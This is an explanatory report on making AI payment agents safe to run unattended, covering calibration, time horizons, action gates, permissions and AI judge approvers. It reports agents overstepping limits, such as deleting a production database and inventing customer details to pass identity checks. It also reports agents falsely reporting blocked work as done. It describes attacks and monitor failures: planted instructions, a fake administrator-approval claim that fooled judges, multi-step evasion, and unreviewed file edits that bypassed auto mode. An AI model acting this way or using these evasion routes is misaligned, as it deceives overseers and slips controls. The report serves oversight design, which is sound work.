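If an agent's confidence scores identified its doubtful decisions, it could escalate those to a person and carry out the rest. This requires the scores to have both good calibration and good discrimination. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the decisions rated at 80% are right. They discriminate well if right decisions get higher scores than wrong ones. An agent that rates every invoice at 95% and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which invoices to send to a person.

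Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, though nearly all the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, though from a very low level, and has stalled or worsened on GAIA. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

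A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and the dashboard's scores run from 0.54 to 0.75. If the payment agent escalated the tenth of its invoices it was least confident about, about 200 a night, a score of 0.75 would let it catch about 37% of its wrong payments. A score of 0.54 would let it catch about 13%, hardly more than the 10% a random selection would catch. These estimates assume that the confidence ratings for right and wrong payments follow bell curves of the same width. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, is one of two that scored 0.54.

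The researchers used these ratings because companies that access the leading models through an API usually cannot see the models' internal probabilities, which might give a better signal. They asked for the ratings after the agent had finished. An unattended system would need them before it acted, when the agent has less evidence of how the task will turn out.

Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

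### Whether greater capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own metrics because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, but only for a model that never fails, which would be consistent and could rightly be certain of every answer. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ as the steady and erratic agents above do, and developers can fix or guard against failures only if those failures fall into a recognisable group.

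The dashboard partly supports the objection. The four most accurate agents, at 74.6% to 80.0%, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, partly because the formula gives higher scores as success rates approach 100%. But their discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, the full range of the table, so greater accuracy did not reliably help agents recognise their errors. Consistency also matters at much higher accuracy, because a company can catch even two errors a night more easily if they always involve the same kind of invoice.

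### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page regularly updated by the AI evaluation organisation METR, presents a different measure of what agents can do by themselves. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

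A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so the horizon does not mean that anyone can leave the model alone for that long. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

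Long horizons are also irrelevant to much unattended work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, the payment run is a one-minute task done 2,000 times, once per invoice, even though the whole run would take a clerk 33 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon can probably handle a one-minute task, but the company needs to know whether it fails once in a hundred times or once in a hundred thousand.

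Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours on METR's previous set of tasks (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, and it would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

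METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve through its 50% and 80% points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but there is good reason to distrust this figure, because METR's standard curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then rises steadily with longer ones.

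The human task times behind METR's time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

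Agents succeed less often on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. Agents do worse when tasks are messier. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that take 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that take 4 to 8 hours. Success ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

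Naam puts the 80% horizon for internal work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, based on figures the companies published. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR's horizons are measured in hours, partly because METR times its tasks using skilled people who are new to the project. Experts who know the work can be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company. That does not explain all of the gap. The quality of finished work is also a problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

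## Rules checked before each action

An agent that pays 99.9% of invoices correctly still makes about two mistakes a night, so the company needs a way to stop a bad payment before the money leaves. Writing R1, R2 and R3 into the agent's instructions should reduce violations, but it does not enforce the rules, because the model can still misapply them on any given payment. The Replit assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

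Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much difference enforcement makes. They gave models a ten-step purchasing project and a simulated user who asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and mentioned finished steps again. A run succeeded only if the agent handled every step correctly. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 38% of runs when it had only its instructions and the conversation. With an accurate checklist of finished and blocked steps, it succeeded in 55%. In one run the model noted that the checklist marked the insurance certificate as done, and then ordered it again. With a direct instruction at each turn instead of the checklist, such as a note that the step was already done, it succeeded in 84%. When software also refused to record any step that broke the rules, it succeeded in 98%.

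Those figures are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. When it reasoned before each reply, the four rates were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A better model therefore gains less from enforcement. But across the two Qwen models and the settings in the main comparison, the success rate stayed between 93% and 98% with enforcement, while it ranged from 25% to 80% with instructions alone.

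### Building a gate

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a small program that takes as input the name of the tool the model has requested, the arguments for the call, and the current state of the records. The gate returns "allow" or "reject", with a reason for any rejection. It calls no AI model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. If the gate rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result.

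For the printer paper, the model might propose a payment of £1,200 to a certain account. The checks for R1 and R2 could look like this:

```
supplier = owner of payment.account in the approved list
if there is no such supplier:
    reject "R1: account not on the approved list"

if spent[supplier, today] + payment.amount > cap[supplier]:
    reject "R2: payment would exceed the daily cap"

spent[supplier, today] += payment.amount
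allow
```

The code looks up the supplier by account number instead of using a name from the model, which could misread the invoice and cause the payment to count against the wrong cap. The amount needs similar care, because the invoice in Danish kroner would pass this check even with the wrong currency.

R2 needs a counter, because a payment by itself does not show how much the supplier has already received that day. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a nearly identical rule for an assistant that transfers money, with a counter for each recipient and day. A trusted clock supplies the day. The agent must not be able to change the clock or the counter, or it could pass the R2 check by resetting the total.

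The company also has to decide when to update the counter. If it waits for the bank to confirm each payment, the counter leaves out pending payments, and the total paid to the supplier can exceed the cap. The code above adds the amount as soon as the gate allows the payment, so the software should subtract it if the bank reports that the payment failed.

Two copies of the agent working at once can cause a similar error. Suppose the cap is £10,000, the supplier has received £9,200, and both copies propose a payment of £600. If each gate reads the counter before the other updates it, both calculate a total of £9,800 and allow the payment, and the supplier receives £10,400. To prevent this, the software has to check and update the counter as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), several current tools check an action when the agent proposes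 it, although the records may change before it takes effect. It is better to apply the rule again to the new data than to block every action whose data has changed, because another payment to the same supplier does no harm if there is still room under the cap.

R3 is much harder to write this way. Code can check that a delivery note exists and carries the right order number, but it has no formula for interpreting "38 ctns, 2 to follow". If warehouse staff entered their carton count in a database, the gate could compare it with the invoice. R3 would then be as easy to check as R1, but only because a person had already made the judgement. Without such a record, a judge model has to read the note and decide whether the goods have arrived, so the check is only as reliable as the model's decision. Ray analyses the resulting trade-off between false blocks and misses.

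Enforcing an unreliable judgement can be worse than leaving the agent alone. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when to act on an earlier intention. A smaller Qwen model scored 63% with no help, but 55% with a gate that enforced a model's judgement about what was due. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

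### When the check itself breaks

The program that checks each action against the rules can crash or lose its connection to the list of approved accounts. The software around it must then either let actions through unchecked (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, so that a bug in a gate could not block a correct action. This is reasonable in a simulation, where a bad action that gets through only spoils a test database. If the payment agent's gate failed open at one in the morning, up to 2,000 unchecked payments could go out. Failing closed is clearly better here, because suppliers would just get their money a day late. But a check on an aircraft's flight controls (engineers call this a shield when it guards a learned controller) cannot fail closed by blocking every command, because the aircraft still needs one.

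Some gates are designed to let an action through after repeated rejections. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to review each action of a simulated customer service agent. If the judge rejected three proposals in a row, the third went ahead so that the conversation could continue. This happened in 28 of 1,980 conversations, and only one of the 28 ended with the task completed. Recalculating the results as if the third rejection had ended the conversation left the success rate unchanged in most settings.

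A gate with wrong data is harder to notice than one that crashes, because it keeps returning answers. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the records their gate relied on, for example by marking unfinished steps as done. With just under one error per run, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%, and with about two it fell to 41%.

Testing the gate before each night's work would catch some of these faults. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used similar tests in *Permission Denied*, a study of programming agents on restricted computers. Before each run, their software attempted forbidden operations to confirm that the computer blocked them, and permitted operations to confirm that they still worked. If a required test failed, the researchers discarded the run. Shortly before one in the morning, the company could submit one dummy payment to an unapproved account and one to an approved account,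 then start the run only if the gate rejected the first and allowed the second.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

No gate can enforce some rules, however well it is written. The theory, as Ray summarises it, goes back to Schneider (2000), who studied monitors that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone by anything that happens later. R1 is a safety property because it is broken the moment money goes to an unapproved account. R2 is one too, because it is broken by the particular payment that takes the supplier over the cap.

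Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back and release them later. Ray asked which rules a gate can still enforce when it must decide before each action and the action is irreversible. He requires the gate to prevent every violation and to leave alone any run that would have obeyed the rule. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked every payment would count as enforcing R1 perfectly.

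Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks it, it may have stopped a payment that somebody would have confirmed a minute later. There is also no point at which the rule has definitely been broken, because the confirmation could still come however long the company waits. The kind of monitor that Ligatti and colleagues described could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both, but Ray's gate must decide on the payment when the agent proposes it.

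The company can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce at the moment of payment. It could require the confirmation before the payment, or forbid new payments to a supplier while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for more than a day. The second rule limits how many payments can go out without a confirmation, but it does not guarantee that every payment gets one.

For the same reason, a gate cannot make an agent take an action. An agent that paid nobody would satisfy R1, R2 and R3 every night. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the failures that remained under enforcement were steps the agent should have carried out but didn't. In about half of those cases, the gate caused the omission because its records wrongly showed the step as blocked.

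Ray also considers whether software can check in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything. This would catch rules that have no effect because of a mistake. Whether such a check is possible depends on the counters that the rules may use. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether a counter is at zero, no program can determine this for every set of rules. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a given state. The gate can still apply these rules one action at a time.

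A program can always find the answer, given enough time, if counters can only go up and rules compare each counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Daily caps for each supplier and a ban on sending anything after a user has withdrawn permission both belong to this simpler class. Subtracting failed payments from the total, as suggested above, takes R2 outside the class for which Ray proved this. A company that wanted the guarantee could leave failed payments in the total and accept some false blocks. In either case, the analysis shows only that a rule can block something, not that it blocks the right things, so a cap with an extra zero would pass.

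### Turning a policy into checks

Writing a rule as code forces the company to settle questions that a sentence leaves open. In R2, "the day" could mean the calendar day or the last 24 hours. A supplier with two bank accounts might have one cap or two, and a refund might or might not reduce the total. A clerk would deal with these cases as they came up, but the company has to decide them before the first night the code runs.

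Language models can help with the translation, but they often produce rules that look right and mean something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which models turned descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid code 96.1% of the time, but the code had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. The survey gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single benchmark. On the simpler project plans used by Zhang and colleagues, newer models extracted the dependencies between steps with at least 99.5% accuracy, but they were less reliable when the user changed the plan. The smaller Qwen model correctly recorded the removal of a prerequisite only 68% of the time. A company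 that uses a model to write its gates should therefore recheck the gates after every policy change. It could run the new gate on last year's invoices and have someone look at each invoice the gate blocks.

That would expose false blocks but not missing rules. None of the three rules forbids paying the same invoice twice. A second payment for the printer paper would go to an approved account, might well be under the cap, and would be for goods that had arrived. R1 also allows the agent to pay one supplier's invoice into another supplier's account, as long as both are on the list.

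Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gap in a version of their test with working software tools. When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished, the smaller Qwen model sometimes completed the prerequisites without being asked, then did the step. The gate allowed this because each action was permissible when the agent took it. A stricter gate that also rejected steps the user had not requested raised success from 88% to 96%.

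Many current tools follow the approach of two systems from 2025. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a small language for writing rules. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the condition to test and the response, such as blocking or recording the action. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents and took only milliseconds per rule. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task, and updates the list as results come in.

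Later work has concentrated on harm that develops over several steps. If a manager must approve any payment above £10,000, an agent can pay £12,000 without approval by sending £6,000 twice, unless the gate adds the two together. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites STAC, an attack method that combines individually harmless calls into a violation and succeeds more than 90% of the time. The paper examines monitors that complement simpler rules by checking the whole sequence of actions. These monitors need a trustworthy record of what has happened and where each piece of data came from.

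These checks can also block many harmless actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If the payment agent's gate flagged good invoices at that rate, it would hold almost 600 of them a night.

### Removing an action altogether

A company can also withhold the permissions an agent would need to take an action. If the agent's login can read the list of approved accounts but not edit it, the agent cannot add an account, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so, and no gate has to detect the attempt. Withholding permissions works well for actions the agent never needs. A gate is better suited to actions that are right only in some circumstances.

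Permissions also stop an agent from going around a gate. Suppose the gate checks every use of the payment tool, but the agent can run its own programs and read the password for the company's bank account. It could then send money without using the tool. Only the software behind the gate should have access to the password. Davidovich and colleagues applied their restrictions through the operating system for a similar reason, so that any program an agent starts is under the same limits.

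Permissions are often wider than the task requires. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to read a landlord's notice and update a standing order for the rent. The notice contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing order to an attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission for the whole tool allows both.

The researchers measured how much unnecessary permission five defences grant. For each of 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, they generated actions that the task did not need and recorded whether each defence would allow them. They weighted each action by its harm, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table gives the weighted share of unneeded actions that each defence allowed and how much it changed the share of tasks completed, in percentage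 points. All five defences used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to make or prepare their decisions.

| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded actions allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each action | 8.1% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | Plans first, then tracks where data came from | 9.0% | −21.6 |
| Progent | A model writes permitted tools and arguments | 10.3% | 0.0 |
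| AC4A | A model writes one policy per task | 11.1% | −35.1 |
| Claude Code auto mode | A classifier judges each action | 30.1% | −3.4 |

For comparison, the researchers calculated that a perfect list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, would allow 35.5%. Adding the exact arguments to the list would reduce this to 0.2%. Most of the protection therefore comes from restricting what the agent can do with a tool, and none of the five defences comes close to what is possible. The results for the first four are too similar to rank them reliably, and the result for auto mode covers a smaller set of actions. The benchmark's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark an action as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on how the researchers constructed the actions.

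The defences differ far more in how many tasks agents complete than in how many unneeded actions they allow. Progent and AC4A allow almost the same share of unneeded actions, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Progent narrows permissions as a task goes on. When Sharma and colleagues turned that feature off, the share of unneeded actions it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.1%.

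These defences have to use the user's request to work out what each new task needs. The payment agent does the same job every time, so the company can be much more precise. Before each payment, ordinary code could issue a permission for one transfer, to the account on file for that supplier and for no more than the amount on the purchase order.

### Testing gates on airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what coded gates achieve. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of the customer service test described earlier, with corrected answers for all 50 tasks. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations and changes, but the booking tools carry out any properly formed request. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

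The researchers wrote four gates, which blocked cancellations that the policy did not allow, baggage changes with the wrong price or allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent had not yet read. With five attempts at each task, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

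Consistency improved even more. Gates raised the model's pass^5 from 8.0% (four of the 50 tasks) to 26.0% (13 tasks). In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. The gate looked up the booking instead of relying on what the customer said, so the agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16.

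About four-fifths of the benefit came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The gates differed widely in precision, the share of a gate's blocks that were right. The researchers judged each block against the correct solution. The cancellation gate made 161 blocks, all of them right, for 100% precision. The baggage gate made 42 blocks, and 40 of them stopped a change that the agent should have made, for 5% precision. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Both gates are deterministic, so the baggage gate would make the same wrong decision every time. Precision does not count missed violations, so a gate with 100% precision may still let many through.

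The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 71.6% of attempts with them and 61.2% without. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not repeat the test and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates on three tasks where they blocked something. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain on the same benchmark with their own gate, which raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Their gate made no difference to the smaller Qwen model, which rarely attempted a forbidden change.

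In the retail part of the benchmark, the tools already reject forbidden requests with an error, so gates had little to add. With gates, successes fell from 40 out of 64 attempts to 37, mostly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. If a company controls the tool, it may be simpler to put the rule inside it. For example, if the company's payment software already refuses unapproved accounts, a separate gate for R1 only adds another place for mistakes.

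The gain depends heavily on the tasks. The gates added 30 points, instead of 12.4, on eight tasks that the researchers picked because this kind of violation was common in them. The researchers wrote the gates from the same policy that the 50 tasks test, and the repeat used new attempts at the same tasks. They did not try repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have produced part of the improvement with less effort.

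### What agents do after a block

A gate can block a bad action and still leave the task unfinished. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept triggering the same rejection and failed all five attempts. A gate's drawbacks therefore include its effect on what the agent does next.

Dantas and colleagues call one such drawback the "verifier tax", after the study by Sah and colleagues. Their survey reports that a judge model blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. It attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes, but in the original study agents without any judge model completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely, so the blocking did not cause the low rate. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details to get past an identity check, and agents did this when nothing had blocked them. In Sah and colleagues'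 example, an agent with no judge model logged in as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test software accepted it.

The two models in that study were small and failed most tasks. They succeeded slightly more often in conversations with no rejections or tool errors (21.3%) than in those with rejections alone (18.7%). The increase in computation was clearer. Agents with a judge model used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although some of the increase came from a planning step that the researchers added at the same time. Coded gates like those of Reddy and colleagues need no extra model calls to run the check. Sah and colleagues also suggest a coded gate against invented details, which would reject any customer or order number that had not appeared in an earlier tool result.

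Davidovich and colleagues offer better evidence on how current agents react to restrictions. They ran 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 programming tasks, first with no restrictions and then on a computer with limited internet access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. All 12 did worse with the restrictions, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%.

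Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions. On the other 82, the agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while more runs timed out or finished with a wrong solution. Agents that hit the limits on internet access did so more than ten times per run on average. For one model on two tasks, the researchers attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a program from its source code when the agent could not download it.

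These workarounds stayed within the restrictions, and that kind of persistence is often useful in programming. It is riskier in an agent that pays invoices, because the more routes the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that no rule blocks. If R2 blocks a payment, for example, the agent might find that the supplier has a sister company with its own cap.

Agents may also report blocked work as finished. Zhang and colleagues found that in 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused to record a step, the smaller Qwen model replied as if the work were complete. The gate had been notifying the agent of a refusal only at the next turn. When they changed it to notify the agent immediately, none of 89 refusals led to a false report. A company should still take its list of completed payments from the bank or the gate, not the agent's summary.

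Another approach is to guide the agent to an acceptable action. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues describe, prevents the model from writing a tool call that breaks a rule, so it has to write one that complies. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. This works when there is an acceptable alternative, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. If a supplier has reached its cap, no payment to it is acceptable that night. The software can then put the invoice on hold, record for the reviewer why the gate blocked the payment, and move on to the next invoice without giving the agent another try.

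## A second AI model as the approver

Code can't check whether a delivery note reading "38 ctns, 2 to follow" satisfies R3, the rule that the goods must have arrived. A clerk could decide during the day, but at one in the morning the company can either hold the invoice or leave the decision to a judge model, a second AI model that reads the request and the proposed action and returns "allow" or "block".

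The best-documented AI approvers are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, which both check programming agents. Both replace a user who would otherwise have to click "approve" every few minutes. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

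### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles actions in one of three ways, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually see and undo them with version control software. Everything else goes to the judge, including web requests, external tools and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

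The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the judge to approve something. It also removes tool outputs, because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. But without those outputs, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

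The judge checks the action against more than 20 rules on matters such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and weakening security. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if unsure. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the same material at more length and decides again. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

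This design could not enforce R3 without changes. The delivery note reaches the agent as tool output, so the judge would see a £1,200 payment but nothing about the two missing cartons.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge reviews only requests to go beyond these limits, for instance to use the network, edit a file elsewhere or open a new website.

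The judge is a separate Codex agent. It receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their output, along with the exact request. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up but rarely does.

A judge of this kind could read the delivery note, but it would also read any instructions planted there. Ray tested the effect of planted text by adding a 16-token claim of an administrator's approval to the text that judge models read. For 8 of 11 models, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

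### What follows a denial

Both products give the agent the reason for a denial and tell it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Codex is also told to stop and ask the user if there is no safer alternative. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The user can also approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the judge reviews the retry and may refuse again.

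After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode turns to the user, or terminates the program if there is no user interface. Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

A limit on total blocks suits short sessions better than long runs. If the payment agent handles all 2,000 invoices in one session and the judge wrongly blocks 1% of them, an average night has 20 false blocks. A limit of 20 would therefore end the run early about half the time. At that rate, a limit of 10 in the last 50 would almost never be reached by chance. Either product's limit of 3 in a row could still stop the run if one supplier sent several unusual invoices together.

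### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run.

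The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This decline is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most prompts are harmless. The experiment suggests that people keep clicking "approve" even when a prompt is harmful. They can be more critical when there is more to consider, as the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

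The testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. The study also compares auto mode with people clicking through a long series of prompts, not with a manager considering a single large payment. Anthropic published no false-block rate for these sessions, which matters because a judge that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

A tired reviewer adds little to auto mode. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked, so some commands may be hard for both to catch.

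Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and because users chose their own mode, which means the two groups may have been doing different work.

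Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and asked for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

### Why miss rates range from 7% to 81%

OpenAI's judge rarely interrupts the agent, according to the company's April 2026 figures. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and does not say how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

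Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases. The judge denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted while trying to help. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. The judge approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, given how readily users click "approve".

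The highest miss rate comes from independent researchers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had very similar names. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request covered. The agent attempted 142 unauthorised changes, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of 111 authorised changes.

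The judge never reviewed more than a third of the changes. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that listed the jobs, and auto mode does not review edits inside the project folder. All 51 unauthorised edits of this kind went through. The judge also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it did review. The overall miss rate depends heavily on one task, deleting stored files, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. On the other three tasks combined, the miss rate was 64%.

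The table compares these results with two others from Anthropic. One uses 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. For the other, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded programming sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more information about the systems it was protecting.

| Test | Dangerous cases | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
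|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users approved |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 142 unauthorised changes | 81.0% | 19.8% |
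| Ji and colleagues, reviewed changes only | 91 unauthorised changes | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The test cases explain much of the difference. The command in the tester study was obviously dangerous, but in the ambiguous requests, an authorised command could differ from an unauthorised one by a few characters in a job's name. The judge could not see the tool output that might have shown whose job it was.

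The tests also cover different actions. The 81% counts every unauthorised change, whether or not the judge reviewed it, while the companies' miss rates cover only cases they gave to the judge. Auto mode is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, but Ji and colleagues counted any change to the wrong target as harm, even one the user could easily undo. They say their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult.

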